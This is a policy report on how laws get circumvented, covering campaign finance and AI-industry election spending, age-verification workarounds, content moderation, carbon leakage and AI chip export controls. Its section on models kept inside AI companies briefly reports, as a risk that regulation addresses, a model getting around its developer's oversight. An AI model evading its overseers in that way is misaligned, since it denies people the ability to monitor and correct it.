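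The study covered companies that had been in the S&P 500 at some point between 1991 and 2008, with lobbying data from 2000 onwards. It compared the same company in different election cycles, controlling for anything that affected its whole industry. In cycles when a company's PAC gave at least one candidate the maximum, the company spent $549,000 more on lobbying, which is half of what the average company in the sample spent per cycle.

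In a second test, lobbying spending jumped when a PAC's largest gift to a candidate reached the $10,000 cap, by $1.6 million in the version with the most controls. If the cap had no effect, spending should have risen smoothly as the largest gift approached that amount. Chief executives responded much less, giving about $110 more of their own money to a candidate who had received the maximum from their company's PAC than to one who had received less.

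The main weakness is that the cap stayed the same throughout the study, so nobody can compare what companies did under high and low caps. A company may care more about politics in some years, perhaps because Congress is considering a bill that affects it. In those years it would probably give the maximum and also lobby more, even if the cap had no effect on its lobbying. Fremeth and colleagues acknowledge that their results are "partial correlations".

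The researchers tried to rule out other explanations. Companies at the cap did not spend significantly more on research, advertising, dividends or acquisitions, so they were not just spending more on everything. The result also held after the researchers allowed for PACs with unusually large budgets. But neither check shows whether a company cared more about politics that year. The second method also works best if companies reach the cap partly by accident, but a PAC can easily choose to give exactly $10,000.

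The size of the effect is also a reason for doubt. The extra $549,000 is about 55 times the $10,000 cap. It seems unlikely that all of this money would otherwise have gone to campaigns, even if a company wanted to give more than the cap to many candidates.

The ban on soft money is a better test, because the law did change. After the ban, the difference in lobbying spending between companies at the cap and other companies with active PACs grew by $539,000 per cycle. This fits the hydraulic thesis, since these companies had just lost a way to spend corporate money on politics. But the lobbying data include only one cycle before the ban, so the difference may already have been growing.

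Steve Weissman and Ruth Hassan of the Campaign Finance Institute, a research organisation, found that most of the large corporate donors of soft money did not give to 527 groups in 2004, after the ban. This suggests that soft money did not simply move to these groups. The groups' income grew from about $150 million in the 2002 cycle to over $400 million in the 2004 cycle, but most of the growth came from wealthy individuals and unions. The investor George Soros alone gave more than $20 million.

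The groups gained roughly $250 million, while the parties lost about $500 million in soft money. Even if every extra dollar had been displaced soft money, the groups would have replaced only about half of what the parties lost. The parties made up much of their loss by raising more money within the legal limits, as the reformers had wanted.

The companies' behavior suggests that the hydraulic thesis is incomplete. Some executives had complained that party leaders pressed them for soft money, which they gave to stay on good terms with the people who ran Congress. Once the law stopped the parties from asking, these companies had less reason to give, and a donation to an independent group would not have earned the same goodwill. The results of Fremeth and colleagues suggest that some may have hired lobbyists instead. The wealthy individuals behaved much more as Issacharoff and Karlan had predicted.

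### Letting the money go to parties

In *Campaign Finance and Political Polarization* (2015), the political scientists Raymond La Raja and Brian Schaffner accept that political money is hard to stop, and argue that it would do less harm if more of it went through the parties. A party wants to win a majority, so it has good reason to put its money into close races and support moderates who can win them. Individual donors and issue groups are more likely to support candidates who share their strong views. La Raja and Schaffner compared state legislatures and found less polarisation where the law let parties raise and spend money freely. They would give parties much more freedom and keep limits on other donors.

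The Supreme Court's majority made a related argument in June 2026, that the limits on coordinated spending had helped to weaken the parties. In the 2024 election cycle, parties raised $2.7 billion and PACs raised over $15.7 billion. Justice Kagan replied that the courts had created this imbalance themselves by allowing super PACs, and she doubted that lifting the limits would restore the parties' role.

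The evidence from the states does not settle the question, because states choose their own laws. A state with strong, moderate parties may be more likely to pass laws that favour parties. Directing money through parties also makes it easier to use parties in the way Kagan describes.

The ruling should provide a new test of the hydraulic thesis. If the thesis is right, some money should return from super PACs to parties now that parties can do more with it. But the largest donors have little reason to switch, because a national party committee can accept only $44,300 from each of them, while a super PAC can accept any amount.

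### AI models that stay inside the company

A developer can use its most capable model for its own programming and research long before it sells the model, or without ever selling it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research argue that this may be dangerous. Outsiders know little about what such a model can do, yet it may have broad access to the company's computers and may help build the next model.

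Keeping a model inside the company removes some risks, because criminals cannot ask it for help with an attack unless they steal it or work there. But theft is still possible, and the model itself could do damage, so a law that applies only on release would miss part of the danger.

California's SB 53 covers internal use, but less strictly than release. A frontier developer must publish a report on a new model when it makes the model available to others, but not when only its own staff use it. Developers above the law's revenue threshold must publish a general safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's own oversight. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The law exempts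 these summaries from public records requests.

Most of the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply once a developer places a model on the European market. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, goes further. Signatories agree to assess and reduce serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to tell the European Commission how they have used the model, including any use in developing or checking other models. But this report is due when the model goes on the market, so developers may never have to report on a model they never put on the market.

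Some companies do more than these rules require. In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described reviewing the model's alignment for 24 hours before staff could use an early version widely. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that it would extend its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities. These measures are largely voluntary, so the companies could weaken or abandon them.

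There is no good evidence yet that a developer has kept a model internal to avoid a law. Developers always use their models internally before release, if only to test them. Few companies would give up the income from selling a model to avoid a public report, though more might if the duties on release became much heavier.

A company could also keep a model internal and sell the model's output, such as software or research. Customers would then get much of the benefit without access to the model. SB 53's duty to publish a report might not apply, because the company has not made the model available to anyone. The EU AI Act's exception for internal use is narrower because, according to the Act's preamble, it does not cover a model that is essential to providing a product or service to others.

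### AI money in the 2026 midterms

By September 2026, AI developers and a few leading investors and executives had given over $180 million to super PACs and related groups, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Their spending in the midterm elections was, like lobbying, a lawful attempt to influence the rules and not a workaround.

Most of the money went to two opposing networks. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation in place of state AI laws, raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz (Scripps News, *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*). Public First supports stricter rules, and its main group raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Meta also launched its own super PAC, partly to oppose state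 AI laws, according to Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025).

The table uses the totals in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published just after the election.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
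| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |

The two totals add up to about $117 million, slightly more than the headline figure. Public First's total comes from the group itself. Both totals are well above the sums in official filings up to 20 October. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* puts those sums at about $34 million for Leading the Future and $39 million for groups that favour stronger safeguards. The sums cover only federal races and leave out the last two weeks of the campaign.

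Other donors spent far more. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC spent $166 million, and Elon Musk gave $486 million to candidates and committees. Only two of the 40 candidates Musk backed with at least $100,000 won, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026).

It is hard to tell how much influence the AI money bought. Leading the Future won most of its races, but many of its candidates were in safe seats and would probably have won anyway. Its best-known success was the defeat of Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and lost a Democratic primary for Congress by 39% to 35%. That race led OpenAI employees to protest, and Brockman withdrew from a planned second donation of $25 million. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million to help elect Byron Donalds as governor, and he then came out in favour of state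 AI regulation. Public First helped to elect legislators who wrote major AI laws in California and Colorado. But a federal law must pass both houses of Congress and usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a few friendly legislators are more useful to the side trying to block a law than to the side trying to pass one.

Much of this advertising was hard for voters to connect with AI. One of Leading the Future's first advertisements praised a Texas candidate for promoting American technology investment without mentioning AI. Super PACs in the two networks had names such as American Mission and Jobs and Democracy PAC. The side that favoured regulation also received millions of dollars from undisclosed donors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Issacharoff and Karlan warned about this loss of accountability.

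Leading the Future, a super PAC that tries to influence AI law, routed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept. A watchdog group alleges that this violated the FEC's campaign finance disclosure rules.

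## Users and speakers who get around online content rules

Online content rules mostly bind websites and apps, but the people who get around them are often users, sometimes millions of them. Carmakers and political donors, by contrast, get around rules that bind them directly. A user can open a different site, give a false date of birth, or connect through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides the user's location by routing traffic through a server elsewhere. Each takes a few minutes and costs little or nothing. Users also rarely risk a penalty, so raising fines changes only what the platform does.

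Platforms can also ignore a rule or do the minimum to comply. Records of age checks suggest that this often matters more than users' ingenuity.

### Age checks in American states

In January 2023, Louisiana began to require pornography sites to verify that their visitors were adults, for instance by checking a government identity document. Another 24 states have since passed similar laws. Pornhub, the largest such site, responded by blocking everyone in nearly all of these states. Its two biggest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, kept operating there without checking ages. Their parent company is in the Czech Republic, and it was unclear whether an American state could sue it.

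*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026), which first circulated in 2025, used Google searches to measure how people responded to age verification laws. It compared states that had passed a law with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of states without one, built to estimate how searches would have developed without the law. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main complying site were down 51%, searches for the main site without checks were up 48.1%, and searches for VPN services were up 23.6%. The results held under many other reasonable choices of method.

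The small gap between 51 and 48 percent doesn't show that almost nobody stopped, because the two percentages have different starting points and Google publishes only relative interest in a search term, not the number of searches. Google also locates people by their internet address, so it counts a Texan who uses a VPN as being somewhere else. Most importantly, the laws were meant to stop only minors, but the data contain no ages, so an adult who doesn't want to upload a driving licence looks the same as a 15-year-old.

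*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) avoids some of these problems by using browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 Americans. The panel's operator knows where each device is based, even when its user connects through a VPN. The table shows what happened to every 100 hours that panel members had been spending on the 25 most popular adult sites.

| Hours | What happened after the restrictions |
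| --- | --- |
| 50 | Stayed on sites that never restricted access |
| 30 | Stayed on restricted sites, probably through VPNs |
| 10 | Moved from restricted sites to unrestricted ones |
| 10 | Stopped |

Half of the viewing therefore continued without anyone doing anything, because the sites that hosted it had ignored the law. The restricted sites would have recorded a loss of all 50 of their hours from the states concerned, since VPN users appear to be elsewhere. But 40 of those hours continued, so the displacement share was 80%.

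Brown and colleagues inferred the VPN figure because they could not see whether a person was using a VPN. They attributed to VPNs nearly all the time that people still spent on restricted sites. Some of that time may have been spent looking at the notice that the site was closed, but this should have become rarer as people learned about the block, and the remaining time did not shrink. The panel also leaves out private browsing and consists mostly of desktop computers, while most visits to Pornhub come from phones.

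The panel has no data on minors' own devices, and the indirect evidence conflicts. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs. If teenagers behave like young adults, the laws affected them less than they affected most people. But viewing fell more on desktop computers in homes with children than in homes without, which could mean the laws affected children more.

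### Age checks in the United Kingdom

Under the UK's Online Safety Act, services that children are likely to use have had to run "highly effective" age checks since July 2025 to keep children from seeing pornography and certain other harmful content. VPN use rose at once. BMG Research's *Children’s circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a report for the British government, cites figures from the regulator, Ofcom, that show daily users of VPN apps doubling to about 1.5 million and then falling to 900,000 by November. The Russian news agency RIA Novosti (2026) reported a July 2026 Ofcom estimate of 2.2 million daily users, up from 1.2 million before the duties began. The two series start from different baselines, so it is unclear whether use climbed again after November or Ofcom changed how it counted.

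Neither series shows how many of these users were children. Ofcom's *Monitoring of VPN usage under the Online Safety Act* attributes the figure of 1.5 million to Apptopia, a company that sells data about apps. A count of app users does not show their ages or why they used a VPN.

BMG Research surveyed 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 in May 2026. About 22% had used a VPN in the past three months, most commonly for privacy. Only 7% of all the children said they used one to reach age-restricted sites, apps or games. About 39% had ever got past an age check, mostly simple checks that ask users to tick a box or enter a date of birth. Only 10% had done so by changing their apparent location. Many received the survey from a parent, so the true figures may be higher.

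Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) found that the ten most popular pornography sites in the UK all had age checks, as did most of the top 100. Estimated daily visitors to about 21,000 adult services had fallen by roughly a third. The estimate doesn't count people who turned on a VPN before browsing, so the real fall was probably smaller. The combined audience of sites that never introduced checks stayed fairly stable, but 10 of the 17 that Ofcom examined gained visitors, and one went from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000.

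Ofcom also tracked the devices of a panel of children aged 8 to 14 between October 2025 and March 2026. In a typical month, 8% visited a pornography site, and half of those visited only sites with age checks. Nearly nine in ten visits lasted less than 30 seconds, which suggests that many children met a check and left. Five of the children had also visited pornography sites in an earlier round, before the checks. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8, but four of the five visited more sites than before. One boy who had visited only Pornhub in the earlier round visited 25 different sites in the later one.

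Five children are too few for a general estimate, and the panel leaves out 15- to 17-year-olds, who are more likely to use VPNs. Still, the panel gives better evidence about minors than any count of searches or downloads. Ofcom concludes that the checks work on individual sites but not yet across the sector, because users move to sites without them. Search engines make this easier. In Ofcom's tests, 33% of first-page Google results and 54% of first-page Bing results for general pornography searches led to sites without protections.

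By July 2026 Ofcom had opened 23 investigations covering 88 adult services, according to its *Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children*. In September, it fined the provider of one site £700,000 for having no age checks and another £30,000 for ignoring a request for information, and the site introduced checks (Ofcom, 2026). But the number of top-100 sites with checks has fallen steadily since January 2026, as sites without them have become more popular.

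### Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. *Early days, early insights* (2026), a report by the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, compares answers from 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the ban and about three months after it. The share with at least one account fell by about a fifth, from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used at least one of the platforms in the past four weeks fell less, from 85.9% to 81.5%. Part of the gap between use and account ownership is lawful, because the ban covers accounts, and anyone can watch YouTube without one.

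Of the children who still had accounts, 50.2% said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2% said a platform had wrongly estimated it. About 37% had listed their age as 16 or over. Fewer used a VPN, probably because few needed one. In March, eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* criticised platforms for letting children repeat the same age check until they passed.

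There were also early signs of children moving to other services. They used messaging apps and online games more often, and the share using Pinterest, which the ban did not cover, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. The share of parents who didn't know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. The survey has no comparison group, so some of these changes might have happened without the ban.

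Other sources also find that most children stayed on social media. In a January survey of 898 parents, about seven in ten children who had used Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok still had an account, according to the broadcaster SBS. Reuters' *Australia toughens kids' social media ban* (2026) describes a *British Medical Journal* study of 408 adolescents, in which 85% of those aged 12 to 15 were still using social media after three months. The government points out that platforms have deactivated or restricted more than 5 million accounts, but one child can have several accounts and can open new ones.

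The government blames the platforms. In September 2026, Parliament doubled the maximum penalty and gave eSafety more power to demand evidence, according to Biometric Update's *Australia expands eSafety powers, doubles penalties in platform accountability push*. In October, the communications minister said she expected court action against Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube (The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban*). The regulator will have to prove that a platform failed to take reasonable steps, not just that children still have accounts.

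### Coded wording

People who post content can also get around moderation without leaving the platform. Many platforms search for forbidden words as a proxy for forbidden meanings. Speakers respond by misspelling a word or replacing it with one that their audience will understand, such as "unalive" for "kill". Speakers can easily invent new spellings, and the platform can't act on a spelling until it notices it. If the platform blocks a wider range of words, it also catches people who use them innocently, including those who are warning others or looking for help.

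In 2012 Instagram restricted searches for several tags that people used to promote eating disorders. For *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities* (2016), Stevie Chancellor and colleagues examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. They found that users altered the spellings of the restricted tags, and that these spellings became more elaborate over time. Posts with the altered tags drew 15 to 30% more participation and support, and expressed more self-harm and vulnerability.

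Moderation did not necessarily make anyone worse, since the people who learned the new spellings may have been the most committed members from the start. The data also cannot show how many others never found those spellings. A filter may still keep newcomers out even if it misses a group's most committed members.

### Banning communities

In 2015 the discussion site Reddit banned two large communities, one devoted to mocking fat people and the other to racism against Black people. Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can't Stay Here*, compared the communities' members with similar Reddit users. More members than expected stopped using their accounts. Those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%, and the communities they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful.

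The researchers counted hate speech with a list of words taken from the banned communities' own posts, so they would have missed any new code words. They also could not follow people who left Reddit. The study is therefore good evidence that the ban improved Reddit, but much weaker evidence about its effect on the internet as a whole.

In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) studied two other communities that set up their own websites after Reddit acted against them. One consisted of Donald Trump's supporters and the other of "incels", men who resent women for not having sex with them. Each new site had fewer posts, active users and newcomers than the old community. But the Trump supporters' posts showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation after the move, while the incels' posts showed no such clear change.

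Both groups therefore lost much of their audience when they moved. Whether the public benefited depends on how much harm a smaller and angrier group does. A similar question arises when political money moves to outside groups.

### Blocking one piracy site or many

British courts can order internet providers to block websites that infringe copyright. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Brett Danaher and colleagues, 2020) estimated the effect of three rounds of such blocks by comparing people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all.

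In 2012 the providers blocked a single dominant site, The Pirate Bay. Its users visited other piracy sites and VPN sites more often and did not increase their use of legal services. In 2013 the providers blocked 19 major sites, and in 2014 they blocked 53. After the 2014 blocks, affected users pirated less and used paid legal services 7 to 12% more. The results for 2013 were similar.

Breadth probably mattered because it left users with worse alternatives. When only The Pirate Bay was blocked, a user could find an equally good site with one search. After dozens of blocks, the remaining sites were likely to be less familiar, less complete or less reliable. Looking for one took time, while a legal subscription was cheap and worked immediately. Blocking only had to make piracy more trouble than the legal service for some users, and each additional blocked site helped do that.

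The orders also did not need the piracy sites' cooperation, because a few large internet providers did the blocking and all of them had to obey British courts. The American age-check laws instead relied on each website to restrict itself.

### Spam, where filters probably did more than the law

The US CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 banned deceptive subject lines in commercial email and required senders to include a postal address and a way to opt out. *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet* (Coyne, 2026) cites a finding by the technology company MX Logic that 97% of spam still violated the Act in 2004. The internet company AOL meanwhile saw a 10% rise in spam from overseas. This was mostly evasion, which was easier because senders were hard to trace.

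The Act was also weak by design. Congress gave the Federal Trade Commission the job of enforcing it but no extra money or staff, and did not let recipients of spam sue the senders. The Act overrode most state laws on commercial email, including stricter ones such as California's and Delaware's outright bans on unsolicited commercial email. CAN-SPAM's failure is therefore poor evidence about what a stronger law could have done.

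Today people rely mainly on private filters, and Google's alone stop hundreds of millions of spam emails a day. These filters have probably protected users more than the Act has, though Coyne does not compare the two. Filters have the advantage of working on every incoming message, even if the sender is anonymous or abroad. But they have not stopped people from sending spam, which still makes up nearly half of all email, at an estimated 160 billion messages a day.

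### Sexual images made with AI

Rules on AI-generated images face the same problems, and a new one, which is that limits on publishing images do not stop people from making them. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a real person without consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, which reduces their spread on platforms that obey the law.

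Several regulators have taken action against websites that make sexual images of real people. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such sites in 2024, and by June 2025 about ten had gone offline or become unavailable in California. In November 2025, Ofcom fined the company behind one site £50,000 for lacking age checks. The same month, eSafety announced that a company running three widely used services had withdrawn them from Australia after enforcement action. Most of these results are local. A service that leaves one country can continue in others, just as Pornhub stayed open elsewhere when it closed state by state.

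Pressure on suppliers has had wider effects. In May 2025 the largest website for sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people, shut down after a service provider cut it off. The same month, a major site for sharing AI image models banned those made to depict real people, under pressure from payment companies. Neither site could easily replace the suppliers it depended on.

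Downloadable models are the new problem, because nobody can withdraw a copy that is already on a private computer. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 publicly available models adapted to depict particular people. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times, and 96% of the models depicted women. Download counts do not show how many people used a model, or for what. Platform rules don't reach someone who runs a model at home, so the law has to act against the user instead. In 2025 the British government proposed to do this by making it a crime to possess an AI tool designed to produce images of child sexual abuse.

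Regulators can more easily act against a large company that runs its own model. In January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to make large numbers of sexualised images of real people. Ofcom opened an investigation, and within days X announced new restrictions. Reporters were still able to obtain such images from Grok afterwards.

### Labels that do not survive

The EU AI Act requires companies to mark the output of their image, video, audio and text generators so that software can recognise it as artificial. One common method attaches a record of the file's origin to the file. The record has to stay attached through every later step, but many apps discard such records when a user uploads a file.

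In October 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded a labelled video made with OpenAI's generator Sora to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. A labelling rule can therefore fail even when nobody is trying to get around it, because it binds the company that makes the content but not the platforms that pass it on.

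Deliberate workarounds add to these losses. Someone who wants to deceive viewers can choose a tool whose developer ignores the rule, so unlabelled content may not be authentic. Labels are more useful for confirming where content came from when its publisher wants people to know.

### What separates blocks that held from those that did not

The closest comparison is between the British and American age checks. Visits to adult sites fell by about a third in the UK, while time spent on such sites fell by about a tenth in the American panel. The two figures measure different things, and the British one overstates the fall because it misses visits made through VPNs. Still, a larger fall in the UK makes sense, because the ten most popular sites there all introduced checks, whereas sites that accounted for half of the viewing in the American panel never restricted access. As with piracy, blocking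 the best-known site achieved less when close substitutes stayed open.

Users are also less likely to get around a rule if they have a legal alternative they are willing to accept. British adults could prove their age and keep using the site, and people who had pirated films could subscribe to a streaming service. Pornhub's American blocks gave adults no such option, so even those who would have accepted an age check needed a VPN to use the site.

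Broad blocks are easier to impose through the few companies that users and websites cannot easily do without, such as internet providers, payment firms and search engines. But relying on these companies gives them great power over lawful speech, and a mistaken block can cut off a whole site.

Even the more successful measures worked best on less determined people. Many British children left at the first age check, while a few tried site after site. Reddit's banned communities lost much of their audience when they moved, but kept a core group. A block can therefore help a lot where the harm comes from widespread casual use, as with children who come across pornography. It helps much less where a few determined people cause most of the harm, because they are the most likely to keep looking for a way around it.

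## Moving abroad and smuggling

A company can get around a law by building its next factory in a country with looser rules, or by renting computers abroad that suppliers at home are not allowed to sell it. Smugglers bring banned goods into the country the law was meant to keep them out of. Economists have studied the movement of polluting industry for decades, and American controls on AI chips now provide a second large body of evidence.

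### Factories that move

Economists express leakage as a ratio:

leakage rate = rise in emissions abroad caused by the rule ÷ fall in emissions at home

Suppose a carbon price leads a country's steelworks to produce less and emit 2 million tonnes less carbon dioxide. Foreign steelworks replace 200,000 tonnes of the lost steel and emit 2.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, or 500,000 tonnes in all. This offsets a quarter of the domestic cut, a leakage rate of 25%, and world emissions still fall by 1.5 million tonnes. If the foreign plants emit enough per tonne of steel, the leakage rate can exceed 100%, and the carbon price then increases world emissions.

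Rema Hanna's *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (2010) examines how American multinationals responded to the Clean Air Act between 1966 and 1999. The Act regulates some counties and industries more strictly than others, so Hanna could compare firms that faced more and less regulation. Regulation led the affected firms to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. The most heavily regulated firms did not favour developing countries, where critics usually expect dirty industry to go. The 5.3% and 9% figures are not leakage rates, because Hanna measured assets and output, not emissions, and a firm can expand abroad without shrinking at home by the same amount.

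For carbon dioxide, most predictions of leakage come from economic models. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion (2014) pooled 25 modelling studies of carbon pricing, which typically predicted leakage of 5 to 25%, with an average of 14%. Studies of what happened after carbon pricing began have mostly found less leakage. Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan (2019) looked for changes in trade after the EU began charging industry for carbon in 2005 and found no evidence of leakage. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022) tracked the emissions of more than 1,100 multinational companies from 2007 to 2014 and found no sign that they had shifted emissions out of Europe.

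Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2015) did find some leakage. Countries that accepted emission targets under the Kyoto Protocol went on to import about 8% more embodied carbon (the carbon emitted in making the imported goods) from countries without targets.

Josh Ederington, Arik Levinson and Jenny Minier (2005) found that the industries with the highest pollution costs tend to be the hardest to move, since a cement works or a refinery is expensive to build and its products are expensive to ship. The European carbon price was also low during the years these studies cover, and governments gave the most exposed industries free allowances to stop them from leaving. The low estimates are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if firms had to pay a high price on all their emissions.

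Some of the leakage in the models happens without anyone moving abroad. When one region burns less oil and coal, world prices fall, and other regions burn more.

### A carbon charge at the border

The EU wants to withdraw the free allowances without driving industry away, so it has introduced a carbon charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. It covers cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must buy certificates for the carbon dioxide emitted in making these goods, at a price linked to what European producers pay. They can deduct any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. A steelmaker that moves production abroad to avoid the European carbon price therefore faces the import charge on any steel it sells into the EU.

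The charge has applied to imports since January 2026, but importers will only start buying certificates for that year in February 2027. It starts low because the EU reduces it to match the free allowances that European producers still receive, which the EU will phase out gradually by 2034. Importers of less than 50 tonnes of most covered goods a year are exempt, which exempts about 90% of importers but only about 1% of the emissions.

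Branger and Quirion found that border charges lowered average predicted leakage from 14% to 6%. The charges cannot prevent leakage caused by cheaper fuel. Exporters with both clean and dirty plants can also send the clean output to Europe and the rest elsewhere, without reducing their emissions. Manufacturers can avoid the charge on steel by shipping finished goods made of steel, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the charge to about 180 such products.

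### Chips redesigned to fit the limit

American chip controls face a harder problem than a carbon tax, because they aim to keep computing power from companies that badly want it and can pay for it. In October 2022 the US began requiring a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies have since obtained this computing power by buying chips lawfully redesigned to fall outside the controls, by renting access to chips in ways that are lawful or arguably lawful, and by smuggling.

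The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both computing performance and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia made versions of its A100 and H100 chips with the same computing performance but slower data exchange, and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 the US dropped the limit on data exchange and relied on total processing performance (TPP), along with a limit on performance per unit of chip area. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The H100 scores 15,832. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,370, just below a threshold at 2,400. But the rule did not count memory speed, which matters a great deal when a model is answering questions, and the H20 can read its memory faster than the H100 can.

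*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports estimates that about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, mostly redesigned ones. Huawei, the leading Chinese producer, made about 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, one of the redesigned Nvidia chips, by April 2025, when the US extended its licence requirement to the H20. Those H20s had as much combined computing power as about 220,000 H100s.

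That works out to about $82,000 for the computing power of one H100. In one American smuggling case, the defendant allegedly bought 27 H100 servers from the manufacturer for $7.6 million, or about $35,000 per chip if each server held the usual eight. Chinese buyers of lawful chips paid more than twice as much for the same computing power. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference because it ignores the H20's fast memory, but the rule still had some value after the redesign.

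The US lifted its H20 restriction in July 2025, but China then restricted H20 imports. In January 2026 the US set much looser limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets officials approve, case by case, sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, so this time officials fitted the limit to existing chips. They also excluded chips not already on sale in the United States, which removes most of the benefit of designing a new chip for the Chinese market.

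For each type of chip, sellers may ship at most half as many to China as to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The Institute for Progress (2026), a think tank, estimates that the rule could allow sales of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of the chips that China could manufacture in 2026.

### Chips rented abroad

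Since October 2023, American rules have also restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies' operations in other countries. But the rules did not expressly cover a Malaysian company that bought the chips and rented their computing power to a Chinese customer. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

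The customers included some of China's best-known technology companies. Miller writes in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem* that Tencent reportedly signed a $1.2 billion contract with a data centre in Japan, and that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, rented from several data centres in Southeast Asia. A senior White House official said in 2026 that the Chinese developer Moonshot had probably trained part of its K3 model on Nvidia chips in Thailand.

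Estimates of China's use of rented foreign chips differ by a factor of two. Miller cites estimates that these chips provide a fifth of the AI computing power that Chinese technology companies use, and says their share could reach a third in 2027. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that they provide two-fifths of China's AI computing power.

The US responded with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it gives companies from China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. It takes 758 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each, to exceed that threshold, or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s, at 54,000 each. Both numbers are far below the tens of thousands of chips that frontier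 developers train on.

The rule counts linked data centres as one, so operators gain nothing by splitting a large cluster between sites. It also requires exporters to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. If a data centre won't answer, the law presumes that the exporter knew about the Chinese customers. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

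The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency behind the rule, also says that some of the earlier rentals were already illegal. It now reads the 2023 rule as covering any data centre that gives a Chinese company more than half of its computing power, and it invites violators to report themselves. Companies that thought they were avoiding the rule may have been breaking it, though no court has yet ruled on this. A court might also reject the new rule. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the power to regulate services as well as exports, since the agency had earlier asked Congress for a law on the subject. The House of Representatives passed such a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, but it has not become law.

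The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because a chip installed there has not been exported. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told ChinaTalk that Chinese companies will rent chips in Northern Virginia instead of Malaysia until the government closes this gap. That would not entirely defeat the rule's purpose, since American authorities can inspect or shut down a data centre in Virginia much more easily than one abroad.

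### Smuggled chips

There are no published sales figures for smuggled chips, so Epoch AI estimated the scale of smuggling in two ways. First, it added up the chips that indictments and news reports alleged were diverted or missing, equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected cases. Second, it estimated how many dealers were selling restricted chips inside China and how many each sold.

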